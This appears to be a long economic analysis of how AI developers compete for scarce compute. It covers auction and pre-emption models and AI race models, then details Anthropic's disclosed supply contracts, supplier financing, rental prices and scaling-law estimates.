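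In Krishna's model, the monopolist sets its price and all other firms take prices as given. In Rodriguez's, all firms compete on equal terms after the auctions. In his example with linear demand, a monopolist earns 100, two firms earn about 44 each, three earn 25 each and four earn 16 each. A supplier sells three blocks of compute one after another, each large enough for one newcomer. A newcomer bids only 16 for the first block because it knows that two incumbents would not stop the next entrant, so the market would end up with four firms. If the monopolist buys that block, newcomers bid 25 for the second and, if they lose again, 44 for the third.

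| Blocks sold in turn | Cost of buying them all | What the monopolist keeps | What it earns by letting newcomers in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 69 | 31 | 25 |
| 3 | 85 | 15 | 16 |

The monopolist buys one or two blocks to keep its market but gives up if three are for sale. In this kind of market, a long enough series of sales always brings in newcomers at every stage. But a supplier seeking the most revenue will often offer only as many blocks as the monopolist will buy. If firms sell identical products and undercut one another until no profit is left, pre-emption always works, because a newcomer would earn nothing and so has no reason to bid.

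*Making Auctions for Transport Capacity to Roll* reaches a similar conclusion about network industries, using simulations based on the Paris–Lyon railway. An incumbent that already has capacity can block a rival's entry when the seller offers all the new capacity at once, but may let the rival in when the seller divides it into successive sales. Quarterly chip sales resemble successive sales. A contract for several years of a supplier's output is closer to a single sale, and should favour developers that are already large.

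Repeated sales can also create a dominant buyer where none existed. *Auctions with endogenous valuations* (Krishna, 1999) studies two identical bidders and finds that one ends up with all the capacity if each additional unit is worth more than the one before. Suppose one block of compute earns a developer 10, two earn 25 and three earn 45. Whoever wins the first block values the next at 15, while its rival values it at 10, and the difference grows with every sale. Increasing returns in production are not enough to cause this, because the result depends on profit, and extra output can push down its price. AI research that speeds itself up could give compute this kind of rising value.

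### When buying compute doesn't guarantee the next model

The pre-emption argument assumes that whoever buys the compute gets the new product. In 1983 the economist Jennifer Reinganum studied a race in which spending on research improves a firm's chance of finishing first but does not guarantee it. In her model, if the new product makes the old one worthless, the incumbent spends less than the challenger and is more likely to lose.

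For example, suppose the next model is worth 100 to the developer that finishes it first. During the race, the incumbent's position is worth 60, because it still sells the current model, and the challenger's is worth 30. Finishing the new model adds 40 for the incumbent and 70 for the challenger, so the challenger has more reason to buy compute. An incumbent that buys less compute probably goes on selling the old model for longer, whereas in Gilbert and Newbery's auction it would lose the prize to its rival immediately.

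AI development has features of both economic models. Training results are uncertain and a better AI model quickly takes sales from an older one, which favours the challenger. But if the older one keeps earning money after the new one is released, the incumbent has less to lose by releasing it, and pre-emption may matter more. Neither economic model includes several incumbents that each fear being overtaken by the others, as today's frontier developers do.

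### One large buyer among identical firms

*Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2007) shows that firms with identical technology and prospects can end up with very unequal amounts of a scarce input. In the model, firms first compete for a fixed amount of capacity through an auction or bargaining, and each unit goes to the firm that values it most. They then decide how much to produce, up to the capacity they hold. Each extra unit of output costs a firm more than the last.

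In a two-firm example, one unit of compute produces one unit of AI service. Customers pay a price of 100 minus total output, and producing *q* units costs a firm *q*²/2. When compute is very scarce, both firms want to use all they can get. Splitting it equally is the cheapest way to produce, because each additional unit costs a firm more than the last.

When compute is more plentiful, using all of it would push the price down so far that the firms would earn more together if one of them bought the surplus and left it idle. With these numbers, this happens once total compute reaches 46.7.

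| Total compute | Smaller firm's compute | Larger firm's compute | Left idle by the larger firm | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 46 | 23 | 23 | 0 | 46 | 54 |
| 48 | 16.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 15.6 | 44.4 | 55.6 |

As total compute rises from 46 to 48, output falls and customers pay more. One firm's share of compute jumps from 50% to 65%, then reaches 72% when the total is 60. This can happen without collusion, because a firm with spare compute gains from buying still more. Each unit it takes leaves its rival with less and keeps up the price of everything it sells. The smaller rival also benefits from the higher price.

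Eső and colleagues find that one large firm remains even as the number of competing firms grows without limit. If the cost per unit is constant instead of rising, a single firm takes all the capacity whenever there is more than a monopolist would use. A fall in demand has the same effect as a rise in supply, so the model predicts more inequality between firms in a slump than in a boom.

McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, finds instead that small firms win most auctions for capacity. Eső and colleagues attribute the difference to how much capacity is for sale. McAfee considers one additional unit, offered to firms that already have capacity. If at least two large firms have spare capacity, neither will pay to keep the unit from a small firm, because the other would share the benefit. Eső and colleagues model a sale of all capacity at once. The chip market lies between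 these cases. Developers already have large stocks of chips, but the world's AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so new chips made up more than 60% of the total.

The top five developers had fairly even shares during a shortage, which fits the model. This is weak evidence, though, because the lottery contest would also produce even shares if developers valued compute about equally. Chips left idle to keep them from rivals would be better evidence, but the chips not yet operating at the end of 2025 were probably just waiting to be installed. SpaceX also leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead of withholding it.

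Hoarding AI chips would also be expensive. Idle chips soon lose value as newer ones are released, and a developer could use them for research instead. A hoarder would have to outbid its direct rivals as well as the advertising businesses, smaller laboratories and others that use most of the world's AI compute. Higher bids would also encourage manufacturers to expand, whereas Eső and colleagues assume a fixed supply. The time to look for hoarding will be after the memory shortage ends, especially if demand for AI falls while new factories are opening.

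### Raising a rival's costs

A developer can gain from a higher chip price without taking all the chips. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) traces this idea to the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who showed in papers from 1983 and 1987 how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, without having to sell at a loss to drive them out. This strategy is profitable if the price of the final product rises by more than the firm's own costs do.

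Suppose a leading developer has bought 80% of its compute at a fixed price, while its rival rents all of its compute by the hour. The leader then buys extra chips, which raises the cost of renting enough compute for one unit of service by $1. The rival's cost per unit rises by $1 and the leader's by only 20 cents. If the price to customers rises by 50 cents, the leader earns 30 cents more per unit and the rival earns 50 cents less. The leader still has to pay for the extra chips, so this strategy works best if it can use them or if a small purchase raises the rental price a lot. It would work less well against a rival that has its own chips, as Google does.

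*Equilibrium strategic overbuying* (Avenel and Christin, 2011) models two firms that buy from one supplier with limited capacity. To shut its competitor out of the market, a firm may buy more than it would if capacity were ample, and may even throw away what it can't use. The model again predicts that one buyer will have most of the input.

The outcome can be better for customers when every firm tries to keep inputs from its competitors. Burguet and Sákovics (2017), in *Competitive foreclosure*, model several firms buying from several suppliers with limited capacity. This rivalry pushes up input prices, but it also leads the firms to buy more in total than they would if they took prices as given. The extra input can partly or even fully offset large firms' tendency to produce too little. High chip prices and large orders are therefore not enough to show that a developer is harming its competitors.

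### What AI race models say about compute

Most recent models of AI races ask whether competition makes developers less careful, and nearly all take developers' compute as given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to modelling chip purchases. In its model, developers buy compute at a set price and divide it between performance and safety. Performance rises with the compute devoted to it, raised to a power. Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, which makes the model a Tullock contest. In one example the power is 0.5, so a developer that devotes twice as much compute to performance as its only rival would have a 59% chance of winning.

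The price of compute is set outside this model, and each developer can buy any amount without raising the price or leaving less for others. Cheaper compute for one developer can still concentrate the market. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer leaves its competitors practically unable to compete, and the winner can then afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy, however, can make a disaster more likely. Developers cannot enter or fully leave the race, so the model does not show how many would survive.

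*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In the model, when the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

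In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), laboratories choose what proportion of their compute to spend on research. Compute doubles every six months whatever they do, so they never bid for it. In an illustrative scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total risk at a given pace stays the same. If each laboratory adds its own risk, they may each slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

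The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model races between two firms without including compute. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the firms advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop, while the risk of disaster depends on the more advanced firm. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but not past a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. In the later *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the firms can also slow down or pause, and going faster has no direct cost.

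In Gui and Dai's *Power Couple?* (2026), developers pay for electricity, and more capable models use more of it because they need more compute. Competition makes developers more sensitive to the price of energy by reducing their profit margins. The model has no separate market for chips. In Zhang and Zhang's simulation, developers compete on price and research within the limits of their computing clusters, but they also don't bid against one another for a fixed supply of compute.

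| Model | What developers choose | Where compute comes from | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Compute for performance and safety | Any amount at a set price | Main analysis uses two developers |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Speed or safety | A given pool of resources | More resources go to speed |
| Gan | Proportion of compute for research | Grows by itself | Usually a faster race, with more total risk |
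| Fudenberg and Koh | When to stop | Not included | Basic model has two firms |
| Gui and Dai | Capability of the model | Developers pay for energy | Thinner margins, so energy costs matter more |

Of the models in the table, only Jensen and colleagues' includes purchases of compute, and none has developers' bids setting its price. These models cannot explain why one developer has more chips than another, though their findings on speed and safety may still be sound. The models with identical firms assume equal compute.

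### Limits on borrowing and chips already sold

The bidding models assume that a developer can spend as much as the compute is worth to it, but lenders and investors may not provide that much money. In the first example, suppose the developer that values compute at $10 billion can raise only $1 billion. Its rival, which values the compute at $5 billion, then spends $1.24 billion and gets 55% of it. The developer with better access to money gets more of the compute, even though the other would have earned more from the chips.

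*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simple test of what a large cloud company can afford. Each year, its AI revenue should be at least

capital spending ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

A company that spends $50 billion on equipment lasting five years, pays $5 billion a year to run it and needs a 10% annual return must earn $20 billion a year: $10 billion to recover the purchase price, $5 billion for running costs and $5 billion for the return. If the equipment lasts only three years, the company must earn almost $27 billion a year. If it lasts five years but the company needs only a 6% return, $18 billion a year is enough, so a company with cheaper capital can bid more for the same chips.

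The paper adds that some of this spending is defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose customers and its partnerships with model developers. As in the pre-emption model, a company may then bid more than the new revenue would justify. *When do auctions ensure the welfare‐maximizing allocation of scarce inputs?* cites earlier work that likewise finds that incumbents' private value for a scarce input exceeds its value in use. But pre-emption can be profitable because it protects a monopoly, whereas several cloud companies that all spend defensively may mostly offset one another's spending and earn poor returns.

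A larger supply of chips would not by itself make developers' shares more equal. In the lottery contest, total spending depends on the developers' valuations, so doubling the number of chips would halve the price and leave the shares unchanged. In practice, extra chips should help developers that need a minimum amount to train a competitive model. They would also help smaller buyers if the largest ones gained less and less from each additional chip.

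Contracts signed in advance can weaken the link between developers' current bids and their current shares of compute much more. Suppose existing contracts cover 80% of next year's supply, and the two developers from the first example bid for the rest. The developer that values compute twice as much wins two-thirds of the remainder, which is about 13% of the total supply and its entire share if it has no earlier contract.

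Resale could undo much of this advantage. A developer that values its chips at $3 an hour would gain by renting them to a rival for $5, unless it lost more in sales to the rival's stronger model than it earned in rent. SpaceX accepted that tradeoff when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. How much scarce compute early buyers keep therefore depends on whether their contracts allow resale and what they owe for unused capacity.

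## What purchase contracts show about bargaining power

Anthropic published the terms of its main supply contracts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It had promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, most of which it must pay even if it doesn't use the computing capacity. Several of those suppliers had also agreed to lend Anthropic money, buy its shares or cover part of its lenders' losses. Neither side seems able to dictate terms, though the largest cloud companies got firmer commitments than the smaller ones.

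Bargaining power comes mainly from having good alternatives. Suppose a cloud company could rent a megawatt of chips (the number that one megawatt can power) to another tenant for $15 million a year, and a developer could rent the same capacity elsewhere for $17 million. Any price between the two leaves both better off than their alternatives would. More tenants waiting for chips raise the lower figure, and more cloud companies with unused chips reduce the upper one. The two sides also bargain over terms other than price. A developer may accept a large minimum payment in return for a lower rate, or pay extra for the right to end the contract early.

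### From a forecast to working chips

A developer first forecasts how much compute its researchers and customers will need. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company has told investors it underestimated its needs in the past.

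A shortage of compute encourages developers to order more than they expect to use, because ordering too little can cost more than ordering too much. Suppose reserved compute costs $3 an hour whether or not the developer uses it, and short-term compute costs $5 an hour. Reserving one more unit saves money on average if the chance of needing it is above 3/5, or 60%. If nobody has short-term compute to rent, the developer has to turn customers away. If each lost hour would have earned $10, the threshold falls to 30%, so it makes sense to reserve some capacity that will probably sit idle.

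Anthropic underestimated demand and bought $5 billion of short-term compute when its contracted capacity fell short, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The company says short-term compute currently costs much more than compute under long contracts.

Anthropic's contract requires it to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and pay any shortfall. Lawyers call such contracts take-or-pay, and Mint's *Explained* calls the arrangement a "true-up". If Anthropic used only $80 billion of services, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion, and the compute it used would have cost 37.5% more than the agreed rate.

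Suppliers usually deliver in stages, and the developer pays as each stage becomes available. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent 460 megawatts for six years from Nscale, a London cloud company, at a West Virginia campus that should open at the end of 2027, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Nscale can bill only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Microsoft had signed a letter of intent for the same site in March but withdrew in the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. A developer can still withdraw at little cost when it has signed only a letter of intent. Nscale soon found another tenant for the campus.

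### What Anthropic owes and when it can leave

The table lists the largest agreements Anthropic has named. Most of the terms come from Tom's Hardware. Google's minimum comes from Infobae, which reports the higher figure in the November 2 version of the filing. A "serious breach" means one that the supplier fails to fix.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google's TPU chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five years per lease | Only after a default |
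| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
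| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After a serious breach or missed targets for delivery or availability |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | After a serious breach or missed delivery dates |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First chips in 2027 | Only after a serious breach |

Google and Amazon have the strongest terms. Each has a guaranteed minimum, and Anthropic can't cancel just because it needs less compute. Nscale and Lambda, an Nvidia-backed cloud company, take on more of the risk of late delivery. Either Anthropic or Lambda can also end $34.9 billion of their agreement if Lambda doesn't secure its data centre lease in time.

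A firm minimum is weaker evidence of a supplier's power than it looks, because lenders want one too. Global Data Center Hub compares Anthropic to a store chain that signs a long lease before a shopping mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to get a bank loan. Even a small cloud company with few other prospects would need such a commitment before it could borrow. Nscale told prospective investors that it had about $51 billion of contracted revenue. If that figure includes the Anthropic deal, Anthropic accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it, which gives Anthropic considerable influence over Nscale despite the fixed term.

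Anthropic's terms on rising costs suggest that it was in a hurry. Some of its power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with yearly price increases and uncapped fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's payments for electricity. A buyer with plenty of powered sites to choose from would probably have resisted those terms.

Anthropic also kept increasing its commitments. It first agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity from Microsoft in November 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*. The minimum was $31.4 billion in the September 2026 draft of the filing and $44.9 billion a month later. Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and then $121.3 billion between September and early November.

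The large cloud companies have a second source of influence because they sell Anthropic's models. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic's fees to sales partners, mostly these three, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. But Anthropic has limited what they get in return for investing. Amazon can own no more than 12% of the company, and its shares carry no votes or board seat.

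### Leasing the building first

Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that are also its rivals. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies build and run. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects these sites to make up a growing share of its compute. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic names Fluidstack, a cloud company, as one of the builders and operators.

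Anthropic plans to secure the building and its electricity early and commit to chips later, when it knows which ones are best and how many it needs. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can have suppliers compete to fill the same building. However, the chip leases last five years, while some of the power contracts last 20. If Anthropic needs less compute in the 2030s, it can let a chip lease expire but must keep paying for electricity under the longer power contracts.

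Comparing developers' capital expenditure would miss most of Anthropic's expansion. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier.

### Why the totals run from $518 billion to $900.9 billion

Anthropic went on signing contracts while journalists were adding them up, and the published totals also count different things.

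| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, September | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX |
| $542–567 billion | Public filing, October 26 | $417 billion of agreements, plus $125–150 billion of TPU capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Press calculations from the October filing | Nine named agreements, including Nscale, Lambda, a larger SpaceX deal and the same TPU capacity |
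| $900.9 billion | Amendment of November 10 | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases, without the $125–150 billion |

Anthropic described about 80% of its $518 billion AI buildout as non-cancelable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom agreements add up to almost exactly that share, and the SpaceX and AMD deals make up the rest.

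Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic then had $54.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and the $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. Anthropic must have signed most of the $417 billion in 2026.

The often-quoted $807 billion figure for Anthropic's computing commitments is a MarketWatch estimate, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. Tom's Hardware reached the same upper limit by adding minimum payments to Google, maximum payments to SpaceX and estimates of TPU purchases that Anthropic has not yet finalized. Anthropic left its own total blank in the October filing.

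On November 2, Anthropic disclosed the total it had previously left blank, $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that nearly all of it is for compute and infrastructure. The named agreements with fixed, minimum or maximum sums add up to about $644 billion, and buildings and power probably account for much of the difference. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* adds $150 to $175 billion for agreements without fixed dollar amounts, probably because it includes AMD's chips as well as the later TPUs.

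Some of the $900.9 billion is uncertain. In the November 2 version, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval. Excluding that amount, Anthropic owed about $682 billion, which is the better figure for judging how firmly it is committed to its suppliers.

### Renting from a rival on 90 days' notice

SpaceX, which has its own frontier laboratory, gave Anthropic a much more flexible contract. Under the terms first disclosed, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the contract on 90 days' notice. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* puts the maximum at $45 billion. Further agreements raised the maximum to $84.5 billion by September 2026 and $120.5 billion by October. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the computing capacity, probably in December.

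Neither side can end the later agreements during their initial periods, the last of which ends in March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice then, it would pay until the end of June. Seven months at the full rate, from December to June, would cost about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion. Listing the whole sum as a commitment therefore greatly overstates what Anthropic has to pay.

The same clause lets SpaceX take its chips back. The clause helps Anthropic if demand falls or cheaper compute appears. But if the shortage gets worse, SpaceX could use the chips for its own models or rent them to someone else for more, leaving Anthropic three months to replace capacity it normally orders at least a year ahead. Anthropic therefore has good reason to pay Google and Amazon for compute they can't withdraw so easily, even though it may not use all of it.

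### What OpenAI's suppliers have disclosed

OpenAI's filing for a share offering is confidential, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from the companies it pays. Microsoft announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon announced a $38 billion agreement the following month and a $100 billion expansion in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would pay Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years. These sums may have changed, and they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the announcements didn't detail minimum payments or exit terms.

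OpenAI's past spending shows how much it has depended on one supplier. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, calculates that Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving customers, and close to half of its $34 billion in total costs. Broadcom, Anthropic's largest supplier by contract value, accounts for about 18% of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in future payments. Comparing past spending with future payments is loose, and OpenAI's agreements with Oracle and Amazon should reduce Microsoft's share. Still, the figures suggest that OpenAI signed its big contracts from a weaker position than Anthropic, which already had several suppliers competing for its business.

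### Suppliers that finance their customers

In the simplest of these deals, a supplier invests in a developer that then buys from it. In November 2025 Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anthropic gets cash, Microsoft gets a long-term customer and a model to sell, and Nvidia sells Microsoft the chips that Anthropic uses. Both investors also profit if Anthropic's shares rise. The full $15 billion investment would cover half of the Azure contract if Anthropic spent it all there.

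Other suppliers tie their funding more closely to the hardware. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, to cover lease payments. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, the notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses agreed revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert them at 85% of the market price. A $1 billion note would then buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. Anthropic's other shareholders would lose most from this when the business was already doing badly.

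A supplier can transfer value to a customer by granting it a warrant, which is the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, which OpenAI can use in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At a share price of $200, the whole warrant would be worth $32 billion. In effect, AMD offered OpenAI a discount on its chips in the form of shares. OpenAI also gains if its order persuades investors that AMD can compete with Nvidia.

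Suppliers can also help a developer borrow. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a similar deal of about $36 billion, which Apollo and Blackstone arranged. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade (Zvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so lenders want protection.

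Broadcom guarantees part of the debt in the $63 billion deal. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference between the sale price and that 72.5%. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $10 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $5 billion, Broadcom would pay $2.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion.

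Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Broadcom has to offer such terms to compete with Nvidia, which also supports its customers' borrowing. AMD and Broadcom have offered especially generous support as they try to take business from Nvidia. But Nvidia would reportedly hold the lease on the Texas data centre that Lambda will use for Anthropic (The Straits Times, *Anthropic seals $44 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda*).

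Critics call these deals circular because the same companies invest in a developer and get the money back as sales. A supplier's revenue may then make demand look stronger than it is. If a customer failed, its supplier could also lose future sales, the value of its shares and the money it had guaranteed all at once. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School adds that guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating the risk in the financial system as a whole.

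Anthropic's suppliers may finance a substantial part of its purchases from them, but far from all. Forlini puts potential financing at $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, about a fifth of the $392.5 billion in Anthropic's main agreements with the three. The rest has to come from customers and other investors. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so its demand does not come only from suppliers' money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that suppliers also bought about a quarter of Anthropic's share sale in November, with AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC taking $26 billion of the more than $107 billion total.

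### What compute costs to rent

Few rental prices for very large customers are public. 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, estimates that Nscale and Lambda are charging about $16 million a year for each megawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Nscale's reported terms of $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts work out to a similar $16.3 million. At $16 million, a chip that needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, would rent for about $3.65 an hour.

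A building with power but no chips costs about $2 million per megawatt a year, according to 22V Research. The other $14 million covers the chips, their operation, borrowing costs and the cloud company's profit. Anthropic can avoid part of that profit by leasing chips and buildings separately, which helps explain Anthropic Direct.

SpaceX's first agreement looks more expensive. ITPro gives its capacity as up to 300 megawatts, so $15 billion a year would be $50 million per megawatt a year, three times Nscale's rate. The real price per megawatt was lower, by an unclear amount, because the payments also covered part of the Colossus 2 data centre. Some premium would be reasonable because the chips were already running and Anthropic could give them up after 90 days.

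Evidence of discounts for large buyers is weaker. Anthropic pays less under long contracts than for short-term compute, but the long contracts are also larger, so the saving could come from either size or length. The Nscale and Lambda deals are similar in size and price, so they don't show what a buyer a hundredth as large would pay. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers get a discount of 5 to 10%, but that applies to buying chips, not renting them. A small developer's greatest disadvantage may be that it can't credibly promise to pay for seven years.

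### Who pays if demand is weak

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less than it has promised its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and much of its revenue comes from contracts that customers can cut back or end with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that in June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. That was about 4% of its $265.6 billion in minimum purchase commitments. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that commit to spending a minimum over several years, much as its suppliers do.

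The payments start well before the 2030s. In the November 2 version of the filing, $69.8 billion was due in the 12 months after September 2026, about a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Payments from then until the end of 2030 average about $116 billion a year. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue was roughly twice its compute spending. To keep that ratio, it would need revenue of about $232 billion a year, 3.4 times the third-quarter rate.

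Anthropic's revenue could reach the required $232 billion if growth continues. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, and at that rate it would get there in less than a year. But growth had slowed from 144% in the quarter before, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million as its compute bill rose. If revenue did reach $232 billion and then fell by 30% while the compute bill stayed at $116 billion, the money left after paying for compute would fall by 60%, from $116 billion to about $46 billion. That would still have to cover staff, sales and all other costs. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which, along with the proceeds of the share sale, would help it through a bad year or two.

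If compute stays scarce, Anthropic's commitments secure capacity from Google and Amazon that rivals can't rent, at less than the short-term price. A developer that waited for more certainty about demand might find nothing to rent for a year or more. But if demand for AI falls across the industry, rivals with shorter contracts could rent the same compute for less, while Anthropic kept paying the prices it agreed to during the shortage.

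If Anthropic could not pay what it owes, its suppliers would lose money too. Amazon built its Project Rainier data centres for Anthropic, and an analyst at the rating agency KBRA says TPUs would be harder to lease again than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Suppliers might therefore accept later payments or lower minimum payments rather than force a default, which gives Anthropic some bargaining power beyond the written terms.

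## How much of a developer's capability its compute explains

Training compute explains most of the rise in the best models' scores since 2023, but much less of how the leading developers rank at any one time. The top five differ in compute by less than a factor of three, and a well-made model can outscore one trained with several times as much compute. However, a developer with a hundredth of the leaders' compute has little chance of reaching first place.

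### From compute to test scores

Researchers call the link between compute and performance a scaling law. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, start from the simplest version, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020:

error = *A* × compute⁻ᵇ

"Error" here measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. If *b* is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by 11%, and cutting the remaining error by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

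Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the law in 2022 by separating the size of the model from the amount of text it learns from:

error = *F* + *G*/*N*ᵍ + *H*/*D*ʰ

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens of training text, and *F* is the error that remains however large both become. A developer that enlarges the model without adding text reduces only the part of the error that depends on *N*. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

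Customers care about what a model can do, and benchmarks measure that better than prediction error does. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows. Mertens and colleagues therefore use the odds, the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, they estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. The table applies that estimate to scores corrected for guessing.

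| Score now | With twice the compute | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 49% |
| 50% | 56% | 69% |
| 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% |

Near the top of the scale, even a tenfold advantage in compute adds only a few points. Those points may still matter a lot, because going from 95% to 98% more than halves the number of mistakes. The ECI combines many tests, so it leaves more room for scores to rise. By the estimate used earlier, ten times the compute adds about 15 ECI points, or roughly a year of progress at the frontier.

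### Separating compute from skill

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect covers improvements that spread to all developers. The developer effect, or "secret sauce", is whatever makes one company's models consistently better than their compute would predict, such as better data or engineering. The rest is specific to the individual model. Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025, the last period, was 0.69, so shared progress by then was worth 7.5 times the compute available in the first period, which ended in September 2023.

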